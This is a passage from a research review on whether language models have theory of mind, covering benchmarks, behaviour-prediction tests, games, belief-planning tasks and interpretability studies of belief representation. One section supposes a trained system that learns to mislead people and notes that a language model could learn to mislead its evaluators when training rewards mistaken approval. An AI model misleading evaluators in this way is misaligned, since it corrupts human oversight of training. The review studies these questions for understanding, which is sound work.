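| OLMo 2 7B | "goes to get" | 4% | 0% | 4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | "thinks" | 56% | 31% | 25 |
| OLMo 2 13B | "goes to get" | 54% | 10% | 44 |
| OLMo 2 13B | "thinks" | 94% | 81% | 13 |
| OLMo 2 32B | "goes to get" | 83% | 25% | 58 |
| OLMo 2 32B | "thinks" | 98% | 65% | 33 |

The 7B model almost always named the wine's real location when the sentence contained "goes to get", and the 13B model usually named the other location when it contained "thinks". The 13B model scored 94% on false beliefs, but the true-belief version showed that this score was misleading. The 32B model's answers depended most on what David had seen. Even so, when he had watched the move and the sentence contained "thinks", it sent him to the old location in 65% of the passages.

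The bias is sensible, because a speaker who knows that the wine is in the fridge would normally say that David *knows* it is there, and "David thinks" suggests that he may be wrong. Trott and colleagues found the same bias in people, about midway in size between the smallest and largest biases in the models. Reading a lot of text could therefore be enough to produce it. What David saw affected people much more than it affected any of the models.

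Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that later training models to follow instructions reduced the bias, while training them to reason step by step strengthened it. But they scored the reasoning models on their next-word predictions, so those models couldn't write out their reasoning first, as they normally would.

In a 2025 study, Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues tested reasoning models on a reworded collection of stories like Sally-Anne and let them reason before answering. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reproduces the results. The models below are all OpenAI's, from 2024 and January 2025, and "effort" is a setting for how much they reason before answering.

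| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini became nearly perfect on false-belief stories but got worse on true-belief stories by the same amount, so its average score didn't change. A test with only false-belief stories would have shown a large improvement. The trade-off isn't inevitable, because o1 improved on true-belief stories with more effort and got almost no worse on false-belief ones.

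### Following the story

Before researchers attribute a wrong answer to a failure to track beliefs, they need to know that the model understood the story. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) checks this with true-belief questions, assuming that a model that fails them has misunderstood the story. The results for "thinks" make that assumption risky, since the verb alone can cause a model to fail a true-belief question. Plain questions about the facts of the story are a safer check.

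Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) asked such questions in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. They added four questions to each of the 192 passages, asking where the object was at the start, where it was at the end, who put it in the first location, and who moved it to the second. They tested saved copies of models from different points in pretraining on these and the belief questions to see which ability developed first.

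Only the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2 scored above chance on the belief questions, and only late in pretraining. The older Pythia models stayed around chance at every size, up to 12B. They were trained on about 0.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with roughly 4 to 5 trillion for OLMo 2, so size wasn't enough without a lot of training text.

In OLMo 2 13B, accuracy on the object's location generally rose earlier than accuracy on beliefs and ended up higher. The earlier rise is what you would expect if the model needs the facts of a story to work out what the characters believe. The higher final accuracy means that the model's remaining mistakes about beliefs don't all come from losing track of the object.

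The model was much worse at keeping track of the people. It could identify Marta as the person who had moved the wine to the fridge, but when asked who had put it in the garage, it tended to name her again. Rivière and colleagues reworded the questions to match each other more closely and got the same result. This is odd because the model can often predict where David will look, and David's belief depends on his having left the wine in the garage himself.

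They also replaced David with Marta in the last sentence. Marta moved the wine herself, so she knows where it is. Yet after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", OLMo 2 13B incorrectly favoured the garage. It favoured the garage more strongly when David had missed the move, as if Marta shared his false belief. OLMo 2 13B therefore failed here to keep each person's beliefs separate, which a belief model has to do.

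Instruction training and related stages later improved the model's answers to false-belief passages that use "goes to get", which are the hardest to pass with a shortcut. They didn't remove its problem with "thinks".

These findings agree with those of Trott and of Kouwenhoven, but the three studies aren't independent, because they all use the same 192 passages and include OLMo 2. Other stories could give different results.

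### Ten ways to change a story

Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) wrote seven basic scenarios for *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind* and altered each in up to ten ways. Five of the changes came from Ullman, including transparent containers and labels that the character can't read. The five new ones include a known trickster who gives false information and an object that changes by itself.

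In one of the new stories, Esther shakes a gift box from her parents and can tell that it holds small pieces, perhaps chocolate truffles or liquorice. According to the card, she will like the present. She has told her parents that truffles are the only sweets she enjoys, so she concludes that the box contains truffles, but it contains liquorice. Nobody moves anything and there is no misleading label, so the model can't work out what she believes by recalling where an object used to be.

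Including control versions, such as those with an open container or a character who already knows the truth, the set had 1,088 questions. Nickel and colleagues gave them to six open models from 2023 and 2024, the largest with 132 billion parameters. All six did much worse on the altered stories than on the classic ones, which the researchers take as a reason to doubt that any of the models has a robust theory of mind.

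They also had the models write down the character's belief after every sentence and compared each step with a human answer key. Writing out the steps improved accuracy overall but lowered it for some kinds of alteration. Models with correct steps tended to give correct final answers. The researchers left out models with built-in reasoning because they couldn't control the format of the steps.

### Newer models and harder alterations

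De Haan and colleagues tested that kind of model: GPT-5 (released in August 2025), DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini (both from earlier that year), and a version of Claude with its reasoning switched on or off. Every model got full marks on the ordinary Sally-Anne stories, and only Grok-3-mini made a mistake on second-order stories.

They then wrote new versions of Ullman's alterations, in case the models had been trained on the originals. One version has a see-through shoebox containing toys and labelled "nike shoes". With reasoning, three of the four models got full marks on the question of what Jake believes is inside, and Grok-3-mini got half. Claude without reasoning also got half. Across all 14 questions, Claude scored 10 points with reasoning and 7 without.

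With reasoning, Claude lost four points, all on two stories about Adu and Lin. In one, Adu puts a flower *on* a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. In the other, Adu puts it in a transparent bag of water, and Lin moves it to an aquarium. According to de Haan and colleagues, when Adu returns he should look for the flower in its new place, because he can see it as soon as he walks in. No model got the chest story right, and only GPT-5 got even half marks for the aquarium story. In its written reasoning, Claude called the chest story "a classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would go to the chest.

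De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they can't picture the room. The wording may also contribute. Both stories still include the sentence that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and asking where he will "look for" something in plain view is a little strange. Some people might also answer "the chest", and without human scores we can't tell how many. But Claude's comment suggests that it recognised the type of story and stopped checking what Adu could see.

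So Ullman's original kind of alteration no longer makes the better models of 2025 fail, but a new kind sometimes does. As of October 2026, there seem to be no published scores on such tests for models released since July. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from that month, still says that leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but that simple changes in format easily disrupt their performance. It adds that a model that can state what someone believes doesn't always act accordingly. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to use actions to lead others to particular beliefs, and its odds of success were about one-sixth as high when the belief was false.

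## Do language models use the beliefs they attribute?

A language model may correctly answer that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket but not use that belief in its other answers. If it has a model of her beliefs, it should also use the belief to predict what she will do, explain what she has done, and choose how to interact with her.

### From what someone knows to what she does

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested whether models use what they say about a character's knowledge to predict her behaviour. They had language models write two-sentence stories about everyday situations, and kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all approved. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the till. The model gets three questions:

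- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
- Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The story doesn't mention what Mary saw, so the model has to know that people can't see into a closed can. A later version of the study covers 21 models, of which GPT-5 is the newest. Guessing would score 50% on each question:

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
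|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 almost always answered that the character didn't know, but in more than a third of the stories it predicted that she would act as if she did. In most of the stories it also judged her behaviour unreasonable, although she had no way of knowing better. The judgement scores don't seem to depend much on the wording of the question. When the researchers tried other wordings on three models, none of the models got more than 30% right.

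The first column probably overstates the models' ability. Mary and the other main characters are always unaware of the problem, so a model that answered "no" every time would score 100%. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 91.8% on awareness, while the larger Llama 3.2 3B scored 62.1%. This looks more like a tendency to answer "no" than an understanding of what people can see. As with the Sally-Anne stories, true-belief versions, in which the character is aware of the problem, would help to distinguish the two.

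### Do hints close the gap?

In another of the stories, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it wrote that the neighbour, "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake inside, would put safety first. Its lengthy reasoning did not address whether the neighbour could know about the snake.

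More specific hints helped much more. When the prompt included the model's own answer to the awareness question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on predicting behaviour rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, and GPT-4o's rose from 49.5% to 82.8%. GPT-4o still got only 42.2% of the judgements right, but telling it to think carefully about what each person is aware of raised that to 86.7%. With both hints, the three models Gu and colleagues tested this way averaged 94% to 97% across all the questions.

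So these models can predict an action from a belief when the prompt draws their attention to the belief, but they often fail to consider it on their own. This matters because someone who asks an assistant for advice about a colleague usually won't remind it to consider what the colleague knows. Built-in reasoning doesn't reliably replace such a reminder. OpenAI's o1 predicted behaviour correctly in 58.8% of the stories, and in 60.2% when it reasoned for longer.

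### One theory of mind, or several?

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, set a stricter standard. They argue that a theory of mind must be a single causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. The model should be coherent, so that predictions follow systematically from beliefs, desires and costs. It should also be abstract enough to apply to situations that differ only on the surface, and consistent, so that its explanations of actions fit its predictions. A system could meet these requirements with a theory quite unlike the human one.

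To test coherence, researchers described a room in which Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o predicted which container he would open for all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. The researchers compared its predictions with several sets of rules, and the set that used Jason's beliefs, his desires and the distance matched best.

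This was an easy test. Under the best-matching rules, Jason crosses the room only if he thinks the box has nothing he likes and the basket does, so the answer is "box" 85% of the time. GPT-4o's answers matched these rules more often than they matched the rule "always choose the box", so it must have got some of the harder cases right.

For abstractness, the researchers moved the same problem to a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. Every combination in the first setting has a counterpart here, with the wait in place of the walk. The table gives the correlations between GPT-4o's answers in the two settings:

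| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The action, from beliefs and desires | 0.48 |
| The beliefs, from the action and desires | 0.78 |
| The desires, from the action and beliefs | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together, from the action | 0.39 |

Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no abstract model of other minds, but part of the mismatch in its predictions may come from a sensible judgement that a long wait is more unpleasant than a short walk. Someone could reasonably predict that Jason would cross a room for an apple but watch a romance he didn't much like to avoid waiting an hour and a half.

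The consistency test avoids this problem because it compares GPT-4o's answers within one setting. Suppose GPT-4o predicts that Jason will open the box whenever he thinks it contains something he likes. GPT-4o is then told that Jason likes only apples and walked to the basket. It should infer that he thinks the box contains only oranges. If it infers that he thinks the box contains apples, its explanation contradicts its predictions.

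The researchers checked this in two ways. They used Bayes' rule to work backwards from GPT-4o's predictions to the beliefs and desires it should have inferred, and compared these with the ones it did infer. They also gave GPT-4o its own inferred beliefs and desires to see whether it would predict the action it had just explained. GPT-4o fell short on both tests in both settings. The second test is stronger evidence because it doesn't assume that GPT-4o handles probabilities correctly, and because many different explanations would have passed.

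Their conclusion that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are "unrelated" goes too far, since an imperfect match can still be close. They tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so their expectation that other models would do no better is a guess. They also took its answers from the probabilities it gave to the next word, without letting it reason first.

People aren't fully consistent either. In the experiment by Keysar, Lin and Barr, most adults reached at least once for an object they knew the director couldn't mean. People might also fail a standard of near-perfect consistency, but we can't tell from this study because its human-like standard is a set of rules rather than people's answers. Gu and colleagues found that people were more consistent than the models on the *SimpleToM* questions. Human inconsistency is a good reason not to demand perfection, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5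 scored 98.5% on questions about what characters know and 64.4% on questions about what they will do.

### Predicting an opponent and playing against one

So far, the models have only answered questions about other people. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. They measure the second by regret, the difference between the best possible score against a given partner and the actual score. Over T rounds, with r*ₜ the reward for the best play in round t and rₜ the reward the player gets, regret is:

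Δ = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Models played 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays Rock, always playing Paper is best, and choosing at random scores an average of 1 point less per round. The simple program in the table records what happened after each move. The last model in the table is a smaller one that was trained to reason using DeepSeek R1's outputs.

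| Player | Correct predictions of the opponent's move | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B version) | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 predicted its opponent's moves almost perfectly but played hardly better than chance, a mismatch that *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the knowing-doing gap. Mixing the three moves evenly is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent, but it makes no sense after the opponent has made the same move dozens of times.

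The reasoning model, by contrast, played slightly better than the simple program, but when asked to predict the opponent's move, it was wrong more than a third of the time. It adapted less reliably when the partner's moves depended on the model's. In one such version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, it correctly predicted 88.9% of the partner's moves but still had a regret of 4.79 per round, compared with 0.25 for the simple program.

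Riemer and colleagues conclude that benchmarks which only ask questions are "broken", because they can't show how a model will treat the people it works with. The games show that a correct prediction may have no effect on a model's choices. They are less informative about theory of mind, because an opponent that always plays Rock needn't have beliefs, and the simple program beats it without representing its mind. When the researchers gave Llama 3 70B the opponent's actual next move, its regret was still 0.24 per round, so at least part of its problem was working out which move wins.

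### Planning what others will believe

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* tests beliefs and action together by having the model, in effect, stage the Sally-Anne scene instead of answering questions about it. The model is in a building with several rooms and must get the other characters to hold particular beliefs. It can't talk to them. It can only move people between rooms, move objects, put objects into containers or take them out, and change objects' properties, such as a laptop's charge. The characters go where the model sends them and believe only what they have observed.

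There are six kinds of goal. In the examples below, the laptop is always in the break room:

| Kind of goal | Where Ava must think the laptop is | Where Liam must think that Ava thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | Break room | |
| False belief | Lobby | |
| True belief about a true belief | Break room | Break room |
| True belief about a false belief | Lobby | Lobby |
| False belief about a true belief | Lobby | Break room |
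| False belief about a false belief | Break room | Lobby |

In a "false belief about a true belief", Liam credits Ava with a true belief that she doesn't hold. The researchers applied each kind to a person's location, an object's location, the container an object was in and a property of an object, and combined up to three goals in one task. They set the 600 tasks in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception.

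Forty people also attempted fifteen tasks each. As a comparison, the models read stories in which the same goals had already come about and answered questions about who believed what. They passed only if they got every question about a story right. The percentages here are calculated from the counts and statistical comparisons in the study:

| | True-belief tasks | False-belief tasks | Questions about false-belief stories |
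|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89% | 55% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% | 7% |

The two oldest models did about as well as people on true beliefs and failed almost completely on false ones. You would expect this pattern from a model that makes the facts match the goal while everyone watches and doesn't plan for anyone to miss a change. High scores on true beliefs in this task are therefore poor evidence that a language model represents what others believe.

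Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about half as high on false-belief tasks as on true-belief tasks, based on these pass rates. The study's regression gives a ratio of one-sixth, but it estimates part of the difference for all the models together, so including the two Haiku models probably makes Sonnet's difference look larger than it is.

Older models did worse on beliefs about beliefs than on beliefs about the world, but people and the newer models seemed to do no worse. Both people and models did worse when they had to achieve several goals at once. GPT-5 succeeded on only 60% to 70% of false-belief tasks that combined three to five goals (the researchers added the larger tasks for GPT-5 alone).

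GPT-5 was the only model to beat the human participants on false beliefs, but the people and the models didn't take quite the same test. The models worked in text, while the people dragged characters around a picture of the rooms because they had done surprisingly badly on a text version in a pilot. The researchers also screened out anyone who couldn't pass two practice tasks. People's results varied less across settings than the models' did, which might mean that the models rely more on associations with particular words and places.

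Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro again did much worse at acting on beliefs than at answering questions about them. Acting is also harder for other reasons, since a model has to plan a sequence of steps and satisfy every goal at the end. GPT-5 had no such gap on average, but its answers only weakly predicted its actions. It succeeded on 82% of the false-belief tasks whose matching questions it had answered correctly, and on 73% of the rest. If it used the same belief model for answering and acting, you would expect a closer connection, unless its mistakes came mostly from something else, such as the wording of the questions.

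### Can a system mislead someone without a belief model?

A stick insect misleads birds without representing what birds believe. Natural selection favoured insects that birds overlooked. Training can have a similar effect on a machine. Suppose a developer rewards a robot whenever Olivia looks for her laptop in the wrong place. The robot tries actions at random, and training strengthens whatever it did before each reward. It may end up moving the laptop only when Olivia is out, without representing where she thinks it is. A language model could learn to mislead evaluators in the same way if its training rewards answers that the evaluators approve by mistake.

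Riemer and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), methods that learn directly what to do can produce the same behaviour as methods that first model the environment. So however often a system misleads people, that alone can't show that it represents their beliefs. Researchers who study animals and infants face the same difficulty, because their subjects might be following rules about behaviour rather than representing beliefs.

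Olivia is just as misled by a robot that has only a habit, but the difference still matters. Such a robot can mislead her in situations like those in its training. A robot that represents her belief could also work out how to mislead her in a new situation, and could recognise that she is mistaken and correct her.

Researchers can tell a habit from a belief model only in situations where the two lead to different actions. They could replace a wall with glass, so that Olivia can see the laptop from outside the room. If the robot has only learned to act when she is out, it will move the laptop anyway. If it represents what she believes, it should recognise that the move will no longer fool her. Researchers would need to look at its first attempt, because with enough further rewards it could learn a new habit for glass walls.

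Researchers could also reverse the goal and ask the robot to make sure Olivia finds her laptop. The robot could use a representation of her false belief to work out what she needs to see, whereas a habit of misleading her would not help.

The planning study meets some of these conditions. The models received each goal in words and had to bring about true beliefs in some tasks and false ones in others, so a fixed habit of misleading people can't explain GPT-5's results. A learned procedure, such as sending someone out before moving an object, might be enough for many of the simple false-belief tasks, but not for the nested ones, where the model also has to arrange what Liam knows about what Ava has seen.

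This makes it plausible that GPT-5 tracked what each character had observed. But the characters never act on their beliefs and don't want anything, so the study can't show whether GPT-5 would predict what someone does by combining their beliefs and desires. Better evidence would come from finding where a model represents Ava's belief, changing that representation, and checking whether the model's plan changes to match.

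## Do language models keep beliefs and facts apart internally?

Researchers can record and change an open-weight model's activations, so they can look there for its representation of a character's belief instead of inferring it from the model's answers. They have found that several models work out both what a character believes and what is true, and that both affect the models' answers. In the most closely studied case, though, the models hold beliefs and facts in the same form, not in separate places, and select between them when they process the question.

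Most of this evidence comes from short, artificial stories and from open models released in 2023 and 2024.

### What probes and interventions can show

A language model processes text token by token through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token has a list of several thousand numbers, and components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The numbers at the last token before the answer have to contain whatever the model needs to produce that answer.

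A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from activations. Let x be a list of activations, and suppose the researchers want to know whether it contains the answer to a yes-or-no question. The probe gives each number in x a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

P(yes) = σ(w · x + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers choose w and b to fit labelled examples, then test the probe on new ones.

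An accurate probe shows that the model's activations contain the information, but the model might not use it. A probe can also learn to compute part of the answer itself, so researchers prefer very simple probes.

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers need to change its activations and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. In the most common method, called an interchange intervention, they run the model on two inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. If copying a few activations from a story about a red cup changes the answer about another cup from "blue" to "red", those activations help determine the answer.

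### Reading and steering a character's belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used both methods on Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one of their stories, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers followed each story with a statement about what the pitcher contains, which gives four combinations:

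| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Oat milk | No | No |
| No | Almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | Oat milk | No | Yes |

They trained separate probes on each attention head for the last two columns. Probes on many heads, in all but the first few layers, could detect whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not detect whether the character believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time.

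A probe could not easily reach that accuracy by itself. Whether Noor believes the statement depends on both the statement and what she saw, and neither alone helps predict the answer. A probe that adds up separate evidence about each can get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%, so the model had probably combined them already. However, the margin is small, and these were the best of about a thousand heads, so chance may have inflated their scores.

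Zhu and colleagues then shifted the model's activations in the directions that the probes had found and asked it what the characters believed:

| Direction of the shift | True-belief stories | False-belief stories | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| A random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "this is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
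| Towards "the character believes this, and it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Without a shift, the model usually answered from the facts. The last shift doubled its score on false-belief stories and lowered its score on true-belief ones by only 10 points. A shift that made the model choose the other answer more often, regardless of the story, would have lowered the second score about as much as it raised the first. The model may already have been distinguishing the two versions, with a bias towards the facts that was too strong for the difference to show in its answers.

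The same kind of shift helped less in other tasks. When the model had to predict what a character would do, its score rose by 11 points on false-belief stories and fell by 4 on true-belief stories. When it had to infer a belief from an action, it gained 22 points on false beliefs and lost 30 on true ones. These directions therefore don't work like a single record of Noor's beliefs that the model uses in every task. This resembles the behavioural results for *SimpleToM*, where models were better at identifying what a character knew than at predicting what she would do.

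In 2024, Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues found that information about the facts appears in a model's earliest layers and information about a character's belief appears in its middle layers. They also found that these representations are sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Even if a probe works with one wording, the model may therefore not represent the same information in the same way when the wording changes.

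### How a model looks up what Bob believes

Probes and steering do not show how the model gets from the story to the answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced those steps in three models: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They tested 15 models on their stories and kept the three that were right more than 80% of the time in both versions of the task. Each experiment used 80 cases, all of which the model answered correctly without intervention.

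In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. If the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains, the answer is "beer". If the question is what he believes the cup contains, the answer is "unknown", because he didn't fill it. The prompt states this rule, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

The model finds the answer by what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. It places one copy of a label with information it may need later, and another copy at the point in the text where the need arises. An attention head then matches the two copies and fetches the information, much as a cloakroom attendant matches a ticket to a coat. This arrangement makes sense because the model processes the story before the question, so it can't pick out the relevant facts in advance.

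For "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?", the steps are:

1. The model gives each character, container and drink an ordering label. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first container, and beer is the first drink.
2. At the word "beer", it stores the labels "first character" and "first container" next to the label "first drink".
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, copies of their labels travel to the last token. They match the labels stored at "beer", and the model retrieves "first drink". This is the binding lookback.
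4. The model uses the label "first drink" to find the word itself and answers "beer". This is the answer lookback.

The researchers located these steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers:

| Information | Where in the text | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the characters and containers | At their names in the story | 20–34 |
| Those labels, stored with the drink's label | At each drink | 33–38 |
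| The label of the correct drink | At the last token | 34–52 |
| The lookup of the word | At the last token | 52–56 |

The best evidence for the labels comes from an experiment on the answer lookback. In the original story, the right answer is "coffee", the second drink. In another story, the characters and containers come in the opposite order and the drinks are new, so the answer to the same question is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the activations at the last token from the other story into the original. The model answered "tea" in all 80 cases when they did this after layer 56, but "beer" when they did it between layers 34 and 52.

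The model answered "beer", which is not the correct answer to either story. The researchers had copied the label "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. If they had copied a word instead, the model would have answered "tea". Someone who thought the model was only associating names with drinks would have had no reason to expect "beer".

They tested the binding lookback in a similar way. When they swapped the characters' and containers' labels in the story but kept the activations at the drinks fixed, the model switched to the other drink. When they let the activations at the drinks change too, the model gave its original answer. In the cloakroom, you get the wrong coat if someone swaps the tickets, but the right one if they also swap the numbers on the coats.

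### When Bob can see Carla

So far, Bob knows only about his own actions. Another version of the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so he should believe that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model then uses a third lookback, the visibility lookback. The model creates a label at the sentence about who can see whom, and uses a copy of that label at the question to fetch information about Carla. It can then answer as if Bob knew what she had done.

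To test this, they took a story in which Bob couldn't see Carla and copied in activations from one in which he could. Copying them at the visibility sentence in layers 10 to 23 changed the model's answer from "unknown" to "coffee". Copying them at the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, the answer changed only when they did both together. This would happen if the model matches two copies of a label in those layers, since changing only one would break the match. The researchers are less sure what the model retrieves after the match. They tentatively suggest that it is Carla's ordering label, which the model could then use to find her drink.

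The visibility lookback is the part of the mechanism most closely related to belief. The model would also use the binding lookback to answer "What did Bob put in the bottle?", which doesn't ask about belief, and the binding lookback builds on earlier findings about how models keep track of people and objects in general. Also, nobody in the restaurant has a false belief. Bob either knows what a container holds or doesn't, so the model could pass by tracking knowledge and ignorance, which Phillips and colleagues consider simpler than tracking beliefs.

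The researchers ran preliminary tests on Llama-3-70B-Instruct with the Noor stories, which include false beliefs. Swapping activations between the true-belief and false-belief versions changed the model's answers, and the pattern across layers was much like that in the restaurant stories. But the model encoded the labels in different directions in the two sets of stories. It seems to follow a similar procedure in both without using a common format for beliefs.

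The models' ability to do this was also limited. With three characters, three containers and three drinks, all three models could still answer when nobody saw anyone else, but none could answer consistently when the story included who could see whom.

### Where belief and fact separate

Suppose a model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." It has to answer "blue" after "Anna thinks the cup is" and "red" after "In fact the cup is". The model might store the two colours in different formats, one for beliefs and one for facts, or it might store them in the same way and choose between them when it reaches the question.

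In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Oliver Steele, Jiangtao Wen and Yuxing Han report evidence for the second arrangement in models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 families. They searched the activations for a subspace, a small set of directions, that controls the model's answer. The search adjusts the directions until copying the activations along them from one story to another changes the colour the model gives for the second story. The researchers then tested the subspace on stories that the search hadn't used.

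The researchers first searched for a subspace using questions about what Anna believes. Copying that subspace also changed the answers to questions about the facts, with 87% to 95% of its full effect in the main tests. A subspace found using questions about the facts worked on questions about beliefs to a similar degree. The researchers call it a value slot because it contains "blue" or "red" without determining whether the colour is a belief or a fact. It also worked when they replaced colours with materials.

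In one of the models, a probe on the activations at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the sentence about reality. But the part of the activations that controlled which colour the model named didn't contain this information, so the probe alone would have been misleading.

The model selects between the belief and the fact at the last token of the question. To show this, the researchers took activations from an unrelated text that mentions someone's belief about another object, in a third colour such as green. They copied a small part of these activations into the unfinished sentence "The cup is", which the model would normally complete with the fact, "red". The model now answered "blue", Anna's belief, and never "green". The copied part therefore made the model answer from the belief but did not carry a colour itself.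 The researchers call it a belief router. A separate reality router made the model answer from the fact, and each router worked in every case.

The two routers use nearly unrelated directions. Using one router in place of the other produced at most 16% of the normal effect in the main comparison across the three families, and at most 28% in any of the models.

In an ordinary run, nobody copies anything into the model, so a further experiment tested whether it uses the routers then. The researchers removed the relevant router's directions from the activations and left everything else alone:

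| Model | Questions about beliefs, before and after | Questions about facts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 95.6% → 0% | 100% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% → 0% | 77% → 2% |

A model tended to answer with the fact when its belief router was removed, and with the belief when its reality router was removed. Removing a random subspace of the same size, or the router for the other kind of question, had little effect. Qwen's results are weaker evidence than OLMo's because Qwen got many of the questions wrong even before anything was removed.

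### Beliefs that the text doesn't state

Anna's belief is easy to represent because the text states it, but in the Sally-Anne story the model has to infer the belief from what Sally saw. Steele and colleagues tested this kind of inference with a story in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them paint it. The model has to say what colour Carol thinks the cup is.

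When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, each of three models changed its answer to that painter's colour in about 99% of 200 stories. When the text stated a character's belief outright, adding a sentence about what that character could see almost never changed the answer. Inferred beliefs therefore depend on what the character can see much more than stated beliefs do. This experiment changed the text, so it can't show where in the model the inference happens.

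The models seem to represent stated and inferred beliefs in largely the same subspace. In the models without instruction training, a subspace found by searching on stated beliefs could control inferred beliefs with 74% to 97% of its full effect, and the same was true in reverse. In the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 7B, the effect of the stated-belief subspace on inferred beliefs fell to 47%, so the overlap isn't complete.

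A useful belief model should also update a character's stated belief when the character sees something that contradicts it. The researchers tested this in GPT-4o-mini using only its answers. When a character believed the cup was one colour and then saw someone paint it another, the model gave the new colour 91% of the time. When she didn't see it being painted, the model kept the old colour 84% of the time.

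### Is a shared slot enough for a belief model?

A belief model doesn't have to store Anna's beliefs separately. A model with a value slot and routers doesn't, but the routers let it use "the cup is blue" to answer questions about Anna without treating that as a fact about the cup. This is close to Leslie's decoupling.

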